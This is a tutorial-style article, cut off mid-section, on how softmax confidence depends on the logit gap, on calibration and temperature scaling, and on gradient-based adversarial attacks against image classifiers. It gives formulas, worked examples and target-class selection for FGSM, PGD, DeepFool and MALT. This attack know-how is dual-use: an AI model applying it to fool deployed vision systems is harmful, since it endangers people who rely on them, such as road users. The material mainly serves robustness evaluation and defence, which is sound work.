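# The logit gap: how it sets a classifier's confidence and how attackers exploit it

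## From logits to a prediction and a confidence

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one class from a fixed list. Most image classifiers today are neural networks, which compute one real number, called a logit, for each class. The class with the highest logit is the prediction. A further calculation converts the logits into probabilities, and the probability of the predicted class is the model's confidence. The logit gap is the highest logit minus the second highest. It is zero when two classes tie for first place and positive otherwise.

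The gap matters for security because anyone who can alter the input can alter the logits. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists cases in which altered images led vision systems to classify stop signs as speed-limit signs and caused autonomous vehicles to swerve into oncoming lanes. Whatever the method, the prediction changes only when another class's logit becomes the largest. A few lines of algebra relate this change to the confidence the user sees.

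### Logits, argmax and softmax

Suppose a classifier with three classes, cat, dog and fox, gives a photograph of a cat the logits 5, 2 and 1. The argmax of a list is the position of its largest entry, so the prediction is cat, and the logit gap is 5 − 2 = 3. The prediction requires only the logits, but probabilities require one more step because logits can be negative and need not sum to 1.

The usual step is the softmax function, which exponentiates every logit and divides by the sum of the exponentials. For K classes with logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$, the probability of class i is

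$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

For the cat photograph, the exponentials are 148.4, 7.4 and 2.7, and their sum is 158.5. The probabilities are therefore 0.936 for cat, 0.047 for dog and 0.017 for fox. The exponential function is increasing, so a larger logit always gives a larger probability. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) lists this among softmax's desirable properties.

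Taking the logarithm of both sides shows what kind of quantity a logit is:

$$\log p_i = z_i - \log\left(e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_K}\right)$$

The term on the far right is the same for every class, so each logit is the class's log-probability plus this constant. This is why people call logits un-normalised log-probabilities. In the example, the constant is 5.066, so the log-probability of cat is 5 − 5.066 = −0.066.

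Adding the same constant to every logit therefore leaves the probabilities unchanged. For example, adding 100 to all three logits gives 105, 102 and 101. This multiplies every exponential by $e^{100}$, which cancels because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator. The converse also holds. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) includes a proof that two sets of logits with identical softmax outputs can differ only by a shared constant. A logit of 5 for an image can't be interpreted without the other logits, because the probabilities depend only on the differences between them.

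Multiplying the logits by a positive number keeps their order, so the prediction is still cat, but it changes the gap and therefore the confidence. Doubling the logits to 10, 4 and 2 widens the gap to 6 and raises the confidence to 0.997, while halving them to 2.5, 1 and 0.5 lowers the confidence to 0.736. Neither change adds information about the photograph. This matters in practice because large logits made some defences look stronger than they were.

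### How the gap limits the confidence

Dividing the softmax formula for class i by the one for class j removes the shared denominator and leaves $p_i / p_j = e^{z_i - z_j}$, or

$$\log \frac{p_i}{p_j} = z_i - z_j$$

The difference between two logits is the natural logarithm of the odds between their classes, and the other classes don't affect it. If the logit for cat is 3 higher than the logit for dog and 4 higher than the logit for fox, cat is $e^3 \approx 20$ times as probable as dog and about 55 times as probable as fox. Each additional unit of difference multiplies the odds by about 2.718.

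Confidence depends on all the classes at once. To express it through differences, divide the top and bottom of the softmax fraction by the exponential of the highest logit:

$$p_{\text{top}} = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \neq \text{top}} e^{-(z_{\text{top}} - z_j)}}$$

For the cat photograph, this form gives $1/(1 + e^{-3} + e^{-4}) = 1/1.068 = 0.936$, as before. Wei, Wu and colleagues (2023) use it in *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification*, partly because it is more numerically stable. With two classes, softmax reduces to the logistic function, $1/(1+e^{-D})$, where D is the logit gap.

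With more than two classes, D alone no longer fixes the confidence, but it does confine it. Every class other than the winner lies at least D below the top, so each term in the sum is at most $e^{-D}$, and there are K − 1 terms. The runner-up contributes exactly $e^{-D}$, and any further classes contribute something positive. Putting the two observations together gives

$$\frac{1}{1 + (K-1)e^{-D}} \;\le\; p_{\text{top}} \;\le\; \frac{1}{1 + e^{-D}}$$

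The confidence equals the lower limit when all the other classes tie for second place. It approaches the upper limit when every class outside the top two has a logit so low that its exponential is negligible. For the cat photograph, with K = 3 and D = 3, the limits are 0.909 and 0.953, and the confidence of 0.936 lies between them.

The number of classes makes an enormous difference to the lower limit, as the same gap of 3 shows:

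| Classes (K) | Lowest confidence at D = 3 | Upper limit at D = 3 | Gap that guarantees a confidence of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.953 | 0.953 | 2.20 |
| 3 | 0.909 | 0.953 | 2.89 |
| 10 | 0.691 | 0.953 | 4.39 |
| 1000 | 0.020 | 0.953 | 9.10 |

With 1000 classes, a clear winner can have a confidence of only 0.020. The other 999 classes then have a probability of about 0.001 each, so the top class is still about 20 times as likely as any one of them. This matters when comparing logit gaps between a ten-class model and a thousand-class model.

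Other papers use bounds similar to the lower limit. *Soft-to-Hard Routing in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) has a lemma that caps the combined probability of all the losing classes at $(K-1)e^{-D}$. This cap is simpler but looser. At K = 1000 and D = 3 it is about 50, which doesn't constrain a probability, and it falls below 1 only when the gap exceeds log(K − 1), about 6.9 for a thousand classes. *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (2025) applies the tighter form to the true class instead of the winning class. It replaces D with the true-class gap, which is the true class's logit minus the highest other logit and is negative when the classifier is wrong. Both limits above hold for the true class's probability with this replacement. If the true-class gap is −1, the true class's probability is at most 0.269.

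The inequalities also bound the gap for a given confidence c. The gap is at least log(c/(1 − c)) and exceeds that value by at most log(K − 1). With a thousand classes, a confidence of 0.9 is compatible with any gap from 2.2 to 9.1. This range widens as the number of classes grows. Confidence can also change while the gap stays the same. Raising the fox logit from 1 to 2 leaves the gap between cat and dog at 3 but lowers the confidence from 0.936 to 0.909.

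### Temperature

Practitioners deliberately scale logits by dividing each one by a positive number T, the temperature, before applying softmax. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) popularised this as a way to correct a trained classifier's confidence. At T = 1 nothing changes. A gap of D becomes D/T, so a higher temperature shrinks the gap and lowers the confidence. The cat photograph has a confidence of 0.736 at T = 2 and 0.415 at T = 10, and the confidence approaches 1/3, an even split, as T grows. As T approaches zero, the confidence approaches 1. The prediction is cat at every temperature.

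*The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) confirms that, for a single classification, lowering the temperature between these extremes steadily raises the top probability and lowers the entropy, a standard measure of how spread out the probabilities are. The paper also shows that temperature can be applied without access to the logits. Log-probabilities differ from logits only by a shared constant, so dividing them by T and applying softmax again gives exactly the same result as using the logits.

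Suppose an adjustment multiplies the list of logits by a matrix, adds a list of constants, and never changes the prediction, whatever the logits are. Mattei and Loureiro prove that any such adjustment must multiply all the logits by the same positive number and add the same amount to each. Softmax cancels the added amount, so temperature scaling is the only linear adjustment that changes confidence and is guaranteed to preserve every prediction. A more flexible adjustment must be nonlinear to offer the same guarantee.

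T is chosen to minimise the cross-entropy loss on labelled examples that were not used in training. This loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true class, averaged over the examples. The search is easy because T is a single number. However, Mattei and Loureiro point out that if the classifier makes no mistakes on those examples, the loss keeps falling as T goes to zero, which pushes the confidence towards 100%. This is a real risk with a small set of examples, and a simple remedy is to forbid temperatures below 1.

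### Calibration, and why confidence is not correctness

Calibration is agreement between confidence and the share of predictions that are correct at that confidence. Among 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, in the example Guo and colleagues use, 80 should be correct. Perfect calibration means that the same holds at every level of confidence. No finite set of test examples can establish this exactly, so researchers estimate the departure from it with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort n predictions into M bins by confidence, compute the accuracy and the average confidence in each bin $B_m$, and average the absolute differences, weighting each bin by its size:

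$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\left|\text{accuracy}(B_m) - \text{confidence}(B_m)\right|$$

Suppose 60 of 100 predictions fall in a bin with an average confidence of 0.95. Of these, 48 are correct, an accuracy of 0.80. The other 40 fall in a second bin with an average confidence of 0.65, and 24 are correct, an accuracy of 0.60. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11.

ECE depends on where the bin edges fall, and it does not measure accuracy. A classifier that gives 0.5 to both classes of a balanced two-class problem has an ECE of zero but is right only half the time. ECE also ignores the direction of the error, so an overconfident model and an underconfident one can have the same score.

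In 2017, Guo and colleagues found that the deep networks of the time were overconfident, while an older and much smaller network was not. A 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, had an ECE of 16.53%. Fitting a single temperature reduced this to 1.26%, while a general matrix adjustment with thousands of parameters increased it to 25.49%. They suggest that the overconfidence comes from the logit gap, although they do not claim to have established the cause. Once a network classifies nearly every training image correctly, its training accuracy can barely improve, but the cross-entropy loss still falls whenever the gap widens, so training keeps pushing the logits apart. In one of their runs, test error fell from 29% to 27% while the network was overfitting the loss, so it got better at choosing the class even as its probabilities got worse.

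*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) argues that comparisons between models should also look at calibration after temperature scaling, because a general tendency to over- or underconfidence can hide other trends. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that newer image models were underconfident on images like those they were trained on. One of these, ConvNeXt, had an accuracy of 86.2% on the ImageNet benchmark and an ECE of 0.094. An older Vision Transformer was less accurate, at 81.8%, but better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.038. ConvNeXt's logit gaps were too small for its accuracy, and temperature scaling reduced its ECE to 0.016. (The 2017 and 2025 figures are not strictly comparable, since the two groups drew their bins differently.) These results show that softmax does not by itself make a classifier overconfident, and that overconfidence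 depends on the model and how it was trained.

Temperature scaling may also fail when the test images differ from those used to fit the temperature. Hekler and colleagues found that, on heavily corrupted images, a temperature fitted on clean photographs left EVA, another of the newer models, worse calibrated than no correction did, by 0.034 at the most severe level of corruption.

Even if a model is perfectly calibrated, about 6 in 100 of its predictions with a confidence of 0.936 are wrong, and you can't tell which ones from the confidence. Softmax also makes the probabilities of the listed classes add up to 1 whatever the input is, so the three-class model, which can only choose between cat, dog and fox, could assign 0.936 to cat when shown a lorry. And since doubling the logits raises the confidence for the example photograph from 0.936 to 0.997, a high confidence may only reflect the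 scale of the network's logits.

Confidence is still useful on ordinary data. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) compared it with a consistency score, which takes more computation and checks whether a prediction stays the same under mild changes such as blur or a small rotation. Across 201 evaluations, confidence was on average better at identifying wrong predictions on clean images in every model family. The order reversed when they tested how well each score separated clean images from attacked ones. A randomly chosen clean image had a higher consistency score than a randomly chosen attacked one 83% of the time, but higher confidence only 37% of the time, where 50% is chance. The attacked images therefore tended to have *higher* confidence than the clean ones, even though no pixel value had changed by more than 2 steps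 on a scale of 255. Calibration describes averages over inputs chosen without regard to the model, so it may not hold for inputs that an attacker chooses to exploit the model. Some attackers change only the confidence and keep the predicted class the same.

### The vocabulary of attacks

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that the model's output changes the way the attacker wants. In a targeted attack, the attacker tries to make the model predict a particular wrong class, called the target class. In an untargeted attack, any wrong class will do. An untargeted attack on the cat photograph succeeds if the logit for either dog or fox exceeds the logit for cat. A targeted attack with fox as the target class has to make fox's logit the highest of the three, starting from 4 below cat's.

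The difficulty of a targeted attack depends on the target class, so success rates should be reported along with how the target was chosen. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) report results for a randomly chosen target class, the easiest wrong class, and the hardest. They treat an untargeted attack as a quicker and often less precise substitute for trying every wrong class and keeping the result closest to the original input.

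"Slightly" needs a measure. Write the change to an image as a list of numbers δ, one for each pixel value, on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is full brightness. Two measures dominate the literature:

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\delta_1^2 + \dots + \delta_n^2} \qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$$

The L2 distance is the Euclidean length of the change to an image. The L-infinity distance is the largest change to any single value, so a limit on it lets the attacker alter every pixel as long as no value changes by more than the limit. Changing all 3072 values of a 32 by 32 pixel colour image by 2/255 gives an L-infinity distance of 0.008 and an L2 distance of 0.43. Changing one value by 0.43 gives the same L2 distance, but an L-infinity distance about 55 times as large. A claim that a model withstands attack therefore means little unless it states which distance it uses and what the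 limit is. Carlini and Wagner add that no such distance matches human perception perfectly, so a limit doesn't reliably separate visible changes from invisible ones.

Finally, attackers differ in what they know about the model. A white-box attacker has complete access to it, including its architecture and parameters, and can compute every logit and how it changes with each pixel. Carlini and Wagner assume this access. They argue that the assumption is realistic as well as cautious, because an attacker without access can train a substitute model, attack that, and use the resulting inputs against the original. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and read the output, which may be a class label alone, a label with its confidence, or the full list of probabilities. With the full list, the attacker can use the log-odds formula to recover every difference between logits exactly.

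## How a small change to the input closes and reverses the gap

An attacker who wants the classifier to label the cat photograph as a dog has to make dog's logit exceed cat's. A white-box attacker can calculate which change to the pixels does this. Write x for the list of pixel values and take the difference between the logits of the true class and the target class:

$$g(x) = z_{\text{true}}(x) - z_{\text{target}}(x)$$

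For the photograph, with dog as the target class, g is 5 − 2 = 3. When g falls below zero, dog is more probable than cat.

### The linear argument

The gradient of g, written ∇g, is a list of slopes, one for each pixel value. Each slope is the rate at which g changes when that value increases and the others stay fixed. A slope of 0.05 means that taking one value from black to full brightness would raise g by 0.05, provided the slope stayed the same all the way. If the slopes are $s_1, \dots, s_n$ and the attacker changes the image by a small δ, then g behaves almost like a straight line:

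$$g(x + \delta) \approx g(x) + s_1\delta_1 + \dots + s_n\delta_n$$

Suppose that no pixel value may change by more than ε, which is an L-infinity limit. Each term of the sum involves one pixel value, so the attacker can choose the changes independently. They lower a value by ε where its slope is positive and raise it by ε where its slope is negative. Every value then takes ε times the size of its slope off the difference, and the total reduction is

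$$\varepsilon\,(|s_1| + \dots + |s_n|) = \varepsilon\,\|\nabla g\|_1$$

The sum of absolute values is the L1 norm of the gradient. For the 3072 values of a 32 by 32 colour image, a mean absolute slope of 0.05 gives an L1 norm of 153.6. With ε = 8/255, a common limit in tests on images of this size, g falls by about 4.8, from 3 to −1.8. Each value contributes only 0.0016 on average.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used this argument to explain why adversarial examples exist at all. Earlier explanations had blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. They pointed out that a linear model with n inputs and an average absolute weight of m can have its output moved by εmn, which grows with the number of inputs even though ε doesn't. In the example, closing the gap of 3 takes a change of about 5/255 to each value. If the mean slope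 stayed at 0.05, an ImageNet photograph with 150,528 values would need only a tenth of one brightness level. (Slopes in a network for larger images may well be smaller, so this isolates the effect of the number of inputs.)

Random noise of the same size moves g far less, because it pushes g up about as often as down and the contributions mostly cancel. If every slope in the example had size 0.05, adding or subtracting 8/255 at random would typically move g by about 0.09, which is 1/55 as far as the attack moves it. This is also why training on noisy images does little to protect a network against the attack. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with two kinds of random noise added. The networks still misclassified 86.2% and 90.4% of attacked images, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without noise.

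### Three routes to the same difference

The linear estimate gives the difference between the cat and dog logits but doesn't show which logit moved. Each attacked row in the table has a difference of −1.8.

| What changes | Logits (cat, dog, fox) | P(cat) | P(dog) | P(fox) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5, 2, 1 | 0.936 | 0.047 | 0.017 |
| Cat falls and dog rises | 3.0, 4.8, 1 | 0.139 | 0.842 | 0.019 |
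| Only cat falls | 0.2, 2, 1 | 0.108 | 0.652 | 0.240 |
| Only dog rises | 5, 6.8, 1 | 0.141 | 0.856 | 0.003 |

Dog is $e^{1.8} \approx 6$ times as probable as cat after every attack, because the odds between two classes depend only on their own logits. Dog's confidence differs between attacks because fox also receives some of the probability. When only cat's logit falls, dog's logit stays just 1 above fox's, and fox receives almost a quarter of the probability. The logit gap is then 1 because fox, not cat, is the runner-up. When only dog's logit rises, it ends 5.8 above fox's, and dog's confidence is close to 0.858, the maximum possible with a lead of 1.8 over cat.

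Lowering the true class's logit is enough for an untargeted attack, but the classifier then predicts whichever other class already had the highest logit. If an attacker who wants fox only pushes cat down to −0.8, fox leads cat by 1.8, but the classifier predicts dog with a confidence of 0.700. To get fox, the attacker also has to move its logit above dog's.

In a real network, changing the pixels usually moves all the logits together, so a third class can win even when the attacker targets the runner-up. Suppose the change that lowers cat to 0.2 also raises fox to 2.5. The difference between cat and dog is still −1.8, but the classifier predicts fox. A negative g therefore guarantees only that the classifier no longer predicts the true class.

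### One step: the fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow and colleagues turned the linear argument into an attack, the fast gradient sign method. The attacker computes the gradient of the cross-entropy loss J with respect to the pixels, keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves every pixel value by ε in that direction:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(x, y)\right)$$

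Here y is the true class. The sign is positive because raising the loss lowers the true class's probability. With two classes, the loss depends on the logits only through g, so this is exactly the change derived above. With more classes, the loss gradient mixes the gradients for all the wrong classes, and the choice of loss matters. The attack takes little compute because it needs only one gradient, computed by backpropagation, the same procedure used to train the network.

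In the paper's best-known example, the image classifier GoogLeNet labels a photograph as a panda with 57.7% confidence. Goodfellow and colleagues changed every value by 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step of an 8-bit image, and GoogLeNet then labelled the picture a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. It labelled the pattern of signs alone a nematode, with 8.2% confidence, so the network doesn't recognise the pattern itself as a gibbon. The panda and gibbon confidences set a minimum for how far the logit gap moved. Before the attack, gibbon had at most 42.3% of the probability, so panda's logit was higher by at least 0.31. Afterwards, panda had at most 0.7%, so gibbon's logit was higher by at least 4.95. The invisible change therefore shifted the difference between the two logits by more than 5.

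On the full MNIST test set of digits, with ε = 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, the method gave a shallow softmax classifier an error rate of 99.9%. A deeper maxout network misclassified 89.4% of the attacked digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A change of 0.25 is easy to see, but people can still read the digits, which are almost purely black and white. Goodfellow and colleagues also attacked logistic regression. Its logit is an exactly linear function of the pixels, so the method finds the most damaging change within the limit. The model's error rate at telling threes from sevens rose from 1.6% to 99%. This is good evidence that adversarial examples don't require a nonlinear model, but it doesn't establish that deep networks are linear over the distances that attackers use.

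The straight-line approximation of the logits becomes less reliable as steps get larger. *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness* (2023) reports that, for a large family of small networks attacked on CIFAR-10, a dataset of photographs in ten classes, average confidence in wrong predictions first rose and then fell as ε grew. If the logits followed straight lines, the class whose logit rose fastest would eventually lead, and its lead would keep growing. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) reports that on some datasets the fast gradient sign method left some images correctly classified however large ε was.

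### Many steps: projected gradient descent

A single step relies on slopes measured at the original image. Suppose that, halfway through the step in the running example, 40% of the slopes change sign but keep their size. The first half of the step still reduces the gap by 2.4. In the second half, the changes to 60% of the values still reduce the gap, but the other 40% increase it, so it shrinks by only another 0.5. Cat still leads by about 0.1. An attacker who measured the slopes again at the halfway point would know which values to change in the opposite direction.

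Projected gradient descent does this repeatedly. The version that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard works as follows:

1. Start from a random point at which every pixel value is within ε of the original.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every value by a small step α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
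4. Bring any value that has gone outside the limit back to the nearest allowed value.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of iterations.

As a formula, with Π for the correction in step 4, each iteration is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha\,\text{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

The correction is called projection. Under an L-infinity limit with ε = 8/255, a value that starts at 0.500 must stay between 0.469 and 0.531, so if a step takes it to 0.535, the attacker sets it back to 0.531. The result must also be a valid image, so *A Direct Approach to Robust Deep Learning Using Adversarial Networks* (2019) includes the pixel range in the projection. A value that starts at 0.99 can then rise only to 1, however large ε is. The fast gradient sign method is the special case with one step of size ε from the original image.

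An attacker using projected gradient descent increases the loss (or decreases its negative), and the attack can get stuck at a low local maximum. Mądry and colleagues investigated how serious this was by restarting the attack from 100,000 random points around individual images. The loss levelled off after a few iterations, and the final values for any one image were close together, with no extreme outliers. The maxima were far apart, so the runs weren't all finding the same adversarial example. The researchers conjectured from these results that no attack based only on gradients would do much better. They acknowledged that isolated, much higher maxima could exist where gradient methods don't find them, so a failed attack is evidence of robustness but doesn't prove it.

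*Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes the attack as the standard benchmark for evaluating defences.

### From a logit gap to a distance

Both methods take ε as given and search for a change no larger than ε that causes an error. DeepFool, an algorithm introduced by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, instead searches for the smallest change that alters the prediction. The size of that change is the input's distance to the boundary.

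Under the linear approximation the distance follows from the gap. A change of L2 length r reduces g by at most r times the L2 norm of its gradient, and it achieves this when it points directly against the gradient. The difference reaches zero when the reduction equals g, so r is g divided by the norm. The boundary with any of the other classes could be the nearest, which gives

$$\text{distance} \approx \min_{j \neq \text{top}} \frac{z_{\text{top}} - z_j}{\|\nabla (z_{\text{top}} - z_j)\|_2}$$

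The L-infinity distance uses the L1 norm instead of the L2 norm, for the reason given in the linear argument. By this measure, the cat photograph is 3/153.6 = 0.0195, or about 5/255, from the boundary with dog.

For a linear classifier, the formula is exact. For a neural network, DeepFool computes the ratio for each class, moves the image to the nearest estimated boundary, and repeats the calculation there until the prediction changes. It multiplies the total change by 1.02 to make sure the image crosses the boundary. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues observed that this usually took fewer than three iterations. They also warn that the procedure is greedy and may miss the smallest change. Because the change it finds alters the prediction, its size is an upper limit on the true distance to the boundary. A guaranteed lower limit requires a bound on how steep the logits can become anywhere near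 the image.

On GoogLeNet, the average DeepFool change was 0.0019 times as long as the image in L2 norm, compared with 0.047 for the fast gradient sign method. This 25-fold difference overstates DeepFool's advantage, because the fast gradient sign method is designed for L-infinity limits, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues ran it with one ε for the whole dataset, large enough to fool the network on 90% of the images. When they measured both methods by L-infinity distance on four smaller networks, the fast gradient sign changes were about 2 to 3 times as large as DeepFool's.

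The ratio explains how an image with a large logit gap can sit close to a boundary. The three hypothetical images below each have 3072 pixel values and differ in their gaps and slopes:

| Logit gap | Mean absolute slope | Confidence with two classes | Estimated L-infinity distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.731 | 8.3/255 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.953 | 5.0/255 |
| 9 | 0.30 | 0.9999 | 2.5/255 |

The image with the highest confidence is the easiest to attack, and only the one with the lowest confidence withstands a change of 8/255. The gap is measured in logits and the distance to the boundary in pixel values, so converting one to the other requires the slope that connects them. For example, doubling all the logits doubles the gap and raises the confidence, but it also doubles every slope, so the boundary doesn't move.

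### Choosing the target class

The runner-up class doesn't always have the nearest boundary. Fox's logit is 4 below cat's, further below than dog's. But if the difference between the cat and fox logits has a mean absolute slope of 0.10, twice that for dog, the boundary with fox is 3.3/255 away and the boundary with dog is 5.0/255 away. The attacker should then aim for fox.

This matters when there are too many classes to attack them all. AutoAttack, a widely used package of four attacks for evaluating defences, makes targeted attempts on nine classes selected by their logits. Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, select them by DeepFool's ratio instead. They take the 100 classes with the highest logits after the top class, divide each logit difference by the norm of its gradient, and attack the nine classes with the smallest results, using a version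 of projected gradient descent. They describe the logit difference as the distance to cover and the gradient norm as the speed. DeepFool recomputes the ratio at every step, whereas MALT computes it once, at the original image.

A ranking made at the start is useful only if the slopes don't change much on the way to the boundary. Melamed and colleagues tested this on networks trained to resist attack. The gradient hardly changed along random directions. It changed more along adversarial directions because small deviations accumulated, but a linear prediction of the logits still followed the real ones closely in the cases they plotted. The logits looked less linear for an image that AutoAttack had failed on. Melamed and colleagues also prove a version of near-linearity for two-layer networks whose training data lie in a low-dimensional subspace, in directions perpendicular to that subspace.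 Networks not trained to resist attack might be less linear.

In tests on nine robust models for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, MALT succeeded on every image on which AutoAttack did. It also found adversarial examples that AutoAttack had missed, in two cases by targeting the classes with the 18th and 52nd highest logits. But robust accuracy, the share of images still classified correctly after the attack, was at most 0.07 percentage points lower with MALT than with AutoAttack, a difference of 7 images out of 10,000.

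The speed-up was much larger, at about 5 times on ImageNet and 3.5 times on CIFAR-100. Melamed and colleagues count 1,900 passes through the network per image for MALT in the worst case, compared with 9,727 for AutoAttack. The nine targeted attempts take 1,800 passes in either method, so the reduction comes from dropping AutoAttack's other attacks. Better targets made those attacks unnecessary on the models the team tested.

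### Does the logit gap predict the distance?

Computing a distance takes many passes through the network, while the logit gap can be calculated from the output of a single prediction. If images with small gaps were also the ones near a boundary, a user could identify fragile predictions without running an attack. The ratio implies that this works when the gradient norm is similar across images, which has to be checked for each model.

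Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, call a model margin-consistent if the logit gap and the distance to the boundary rank all images in the same order. They prove that a model is margin-consistent if and only if, for every limit ε, some threshold on the gap separates the images that an attacker can flip from those that they can't. No real network meets this condition perfectly, so they use the Kendall rank correlation to measure how close a network comes. This is the share of image pairs that the two measures put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no relation. If there are no ties, a correlation of 0.75 means that the measures agree on 87.5% of pairs.

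They tested 32 models trained on adversarial examples, 19 for CIFAR-10 and 13 for CIFAR-100, including some they had trained themselves. Computing an image's exact distance to the decision boundary is infeasible for deep networks, so they estimated it for 10,000 test images per model with an attack that looks for the smallest change that causes a misclassification. To check the estimates, they calculated the share of images that were correctly classified and more than 8/255 from a boundary, then compared it with the robust accuracy measured by AutoAttack. The two figures differed on average by 1.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.48 on CIFAR-100.

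For 30 of the models, the correlation was between 0.68 and 0.85. In these models, a randomly chosen image that an attacker could flip within 8/255 had a smaller gap than a randomly chosen robust one 93% to 98% of the time. A gap threshold that catches 95% of the vulnerable images would also flag between 12% and 33% of the robust ones.

The other two models had correlations of 0.28 and 0.43, and catching 95% of their vulnerable images meant also flagging about 83% of the robust ones. The model with a correlation of 0.43 had a robust accuracy of 63.9%, the third highest of the CIFAR-10 models, so weak robustness doesn't explain the exceptions. Both models were trained with methods designed to increase the distance to the boundary directly. This may explain the low correlations, but two models are too few to establish a cause. Anyone who wants to use the gap as a warning therefore has to check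 the model first, by attacking a sample of images.

A network's internal values can contain information about distance even when the gap no longer does. Ngnawé and colleagues used 5,000 training images to train a small additional network to predict the estimated distance from the values in the layer just before the logits. This raised the two low correlations to 0.57 and 0.62. False alarms fell from about 83% of robust images to 51% and 33%.

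MALT's successes with the 18th and 52nd classes are compatible with the high correlations because the two studies made different comparisons. Ngnawé and colleagues compared different images, using only the gap to the runner-up, while Melamed and colleagues compared different target classes for the same image. The gap can therefore be a good indicator of which images are fragile even when the order of the logits doesn't reliably show which wrong class is nearest.

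The correlations also apply only to ordinary test images and models with some robustness, the conditions under which Ngnawé and colleagues measured them. In an undefended network, nearly every image is close to a boundary, so there is little difference in distance by which to rank them. Images that an attacker has already altered can have small or large gaps. The adversarial examples that Ngnawé and colleagues generated to estimate distances had very small gaps, as expected from an attack that stops at the boundary. The gibbon picture, with a confidence of 99.3%, had a gap of at least 4.95, so a threshold on the gap would not have caught it.

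## What each attack objective does to the logits

Projected gradient descent moves an image in the direction that raises its objective, so the objective determines which logits change. Mądry and colleagues used cross-entropy. If there are only two classes, the alternatives described below that still work move the image in the same direction as cross-entropy does. With three or more classes, the objectives treat the classes outside the top two differently, and two attacks on the same network can then give robust accuracies 20 percentage points apart.

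### Cross-entropy

For an image whose true class is y, the cross-entropy loss is

$$J = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log\left(e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_K}\right)$$

Raising any logit $z_i$ slightly raises the second term at a rate of $p_i$. Raising the true logit also lowers the first term at a rate of 1, so its overall rate is $p_y - 1$. The pixels affect the loss only through the logits, so the chain rule multiplies each rate by the gradient of its logit:

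$$\nabla J = (p_y - 1)\nabla z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i \nabla z_i$$

An attacker who follows this gradient pushes the true logit down with weight $1 - p_y$ and every other logit up with a weight equal to its class's probability. For the cat photograph, the weights are −0.064 for cat, 0.047 for dog and 0.017 for fox. They add up to zero because the probabilities add up to 1.

All the weights are small while the model is confident in the true class. This doesn't affect the sign step, which ignores the gradient's size, unless the weights are so small that the computer rounds the gradient to zero. The push on the logits gets stronger as the true class's probability falls, and it stays near full strength after the model has made a mistake.

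In a targeted attack, the attacker raises the log-probability of the target class t instead. The gradient becomes $(1 - p_t)\nabla z_t - \sum_{i \neq t} p_i \nabla z_i$. With dog as the target, the weights are 0.953 on dog, −0.936 on cat and −0.017 on fox. *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (Ozbulak, Gasparyan et al., 2020) shows that this gradient is almost exactly the target's logit gradient minus the original class's while the model is confident in the original class, and that it fades to zero as the model becomes confident in the target. Taking the sign doesn't help once the computed gradient is exactly zero. Targeted cross-entropy is therefore strong at the start, when the untargeted form is weak, but it can't raise the target's logit much further once the target has almost all the probability.

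The untargeted form has another weakness, which comes from spreading the upward push over all the wrong classes. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) contains a small example with two inputs and three linear logits, $-x_2$, $-x_1$ and $x_1$. At the point (0, −1) the logits are 1, 0 and 0, and class 1 is correct. The attacker may move the point by an L2 distance of 0.8:

| Objective maximised | New point | Logits | Probability of class 1 | Prediction |
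|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | (0, −0.2) | 0.2, 0, 0 | 0.379 | Class 1 |
| Margin loss | (0.566, −0.434) | 0.434, −0.566, 0.566 | 0.399 | Class 3 |

Cross-entropy is highest where the two wrong classes are equally probable, and neither is more probable than the true class there. This point is the true maximum of cross-entropy within the limit, so the attack's failure isn't due to the optimiser. In general, a low probability for the true class guarantees a mistake only when it is below 1/K, where K is the number of classes.

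### The margin loss, the ratio and the probability margin

The margin loss is the true-class gap with its sign reversed:

$$L_{\text{margin}} = \max_{i \neq y} z_i - z_y$$

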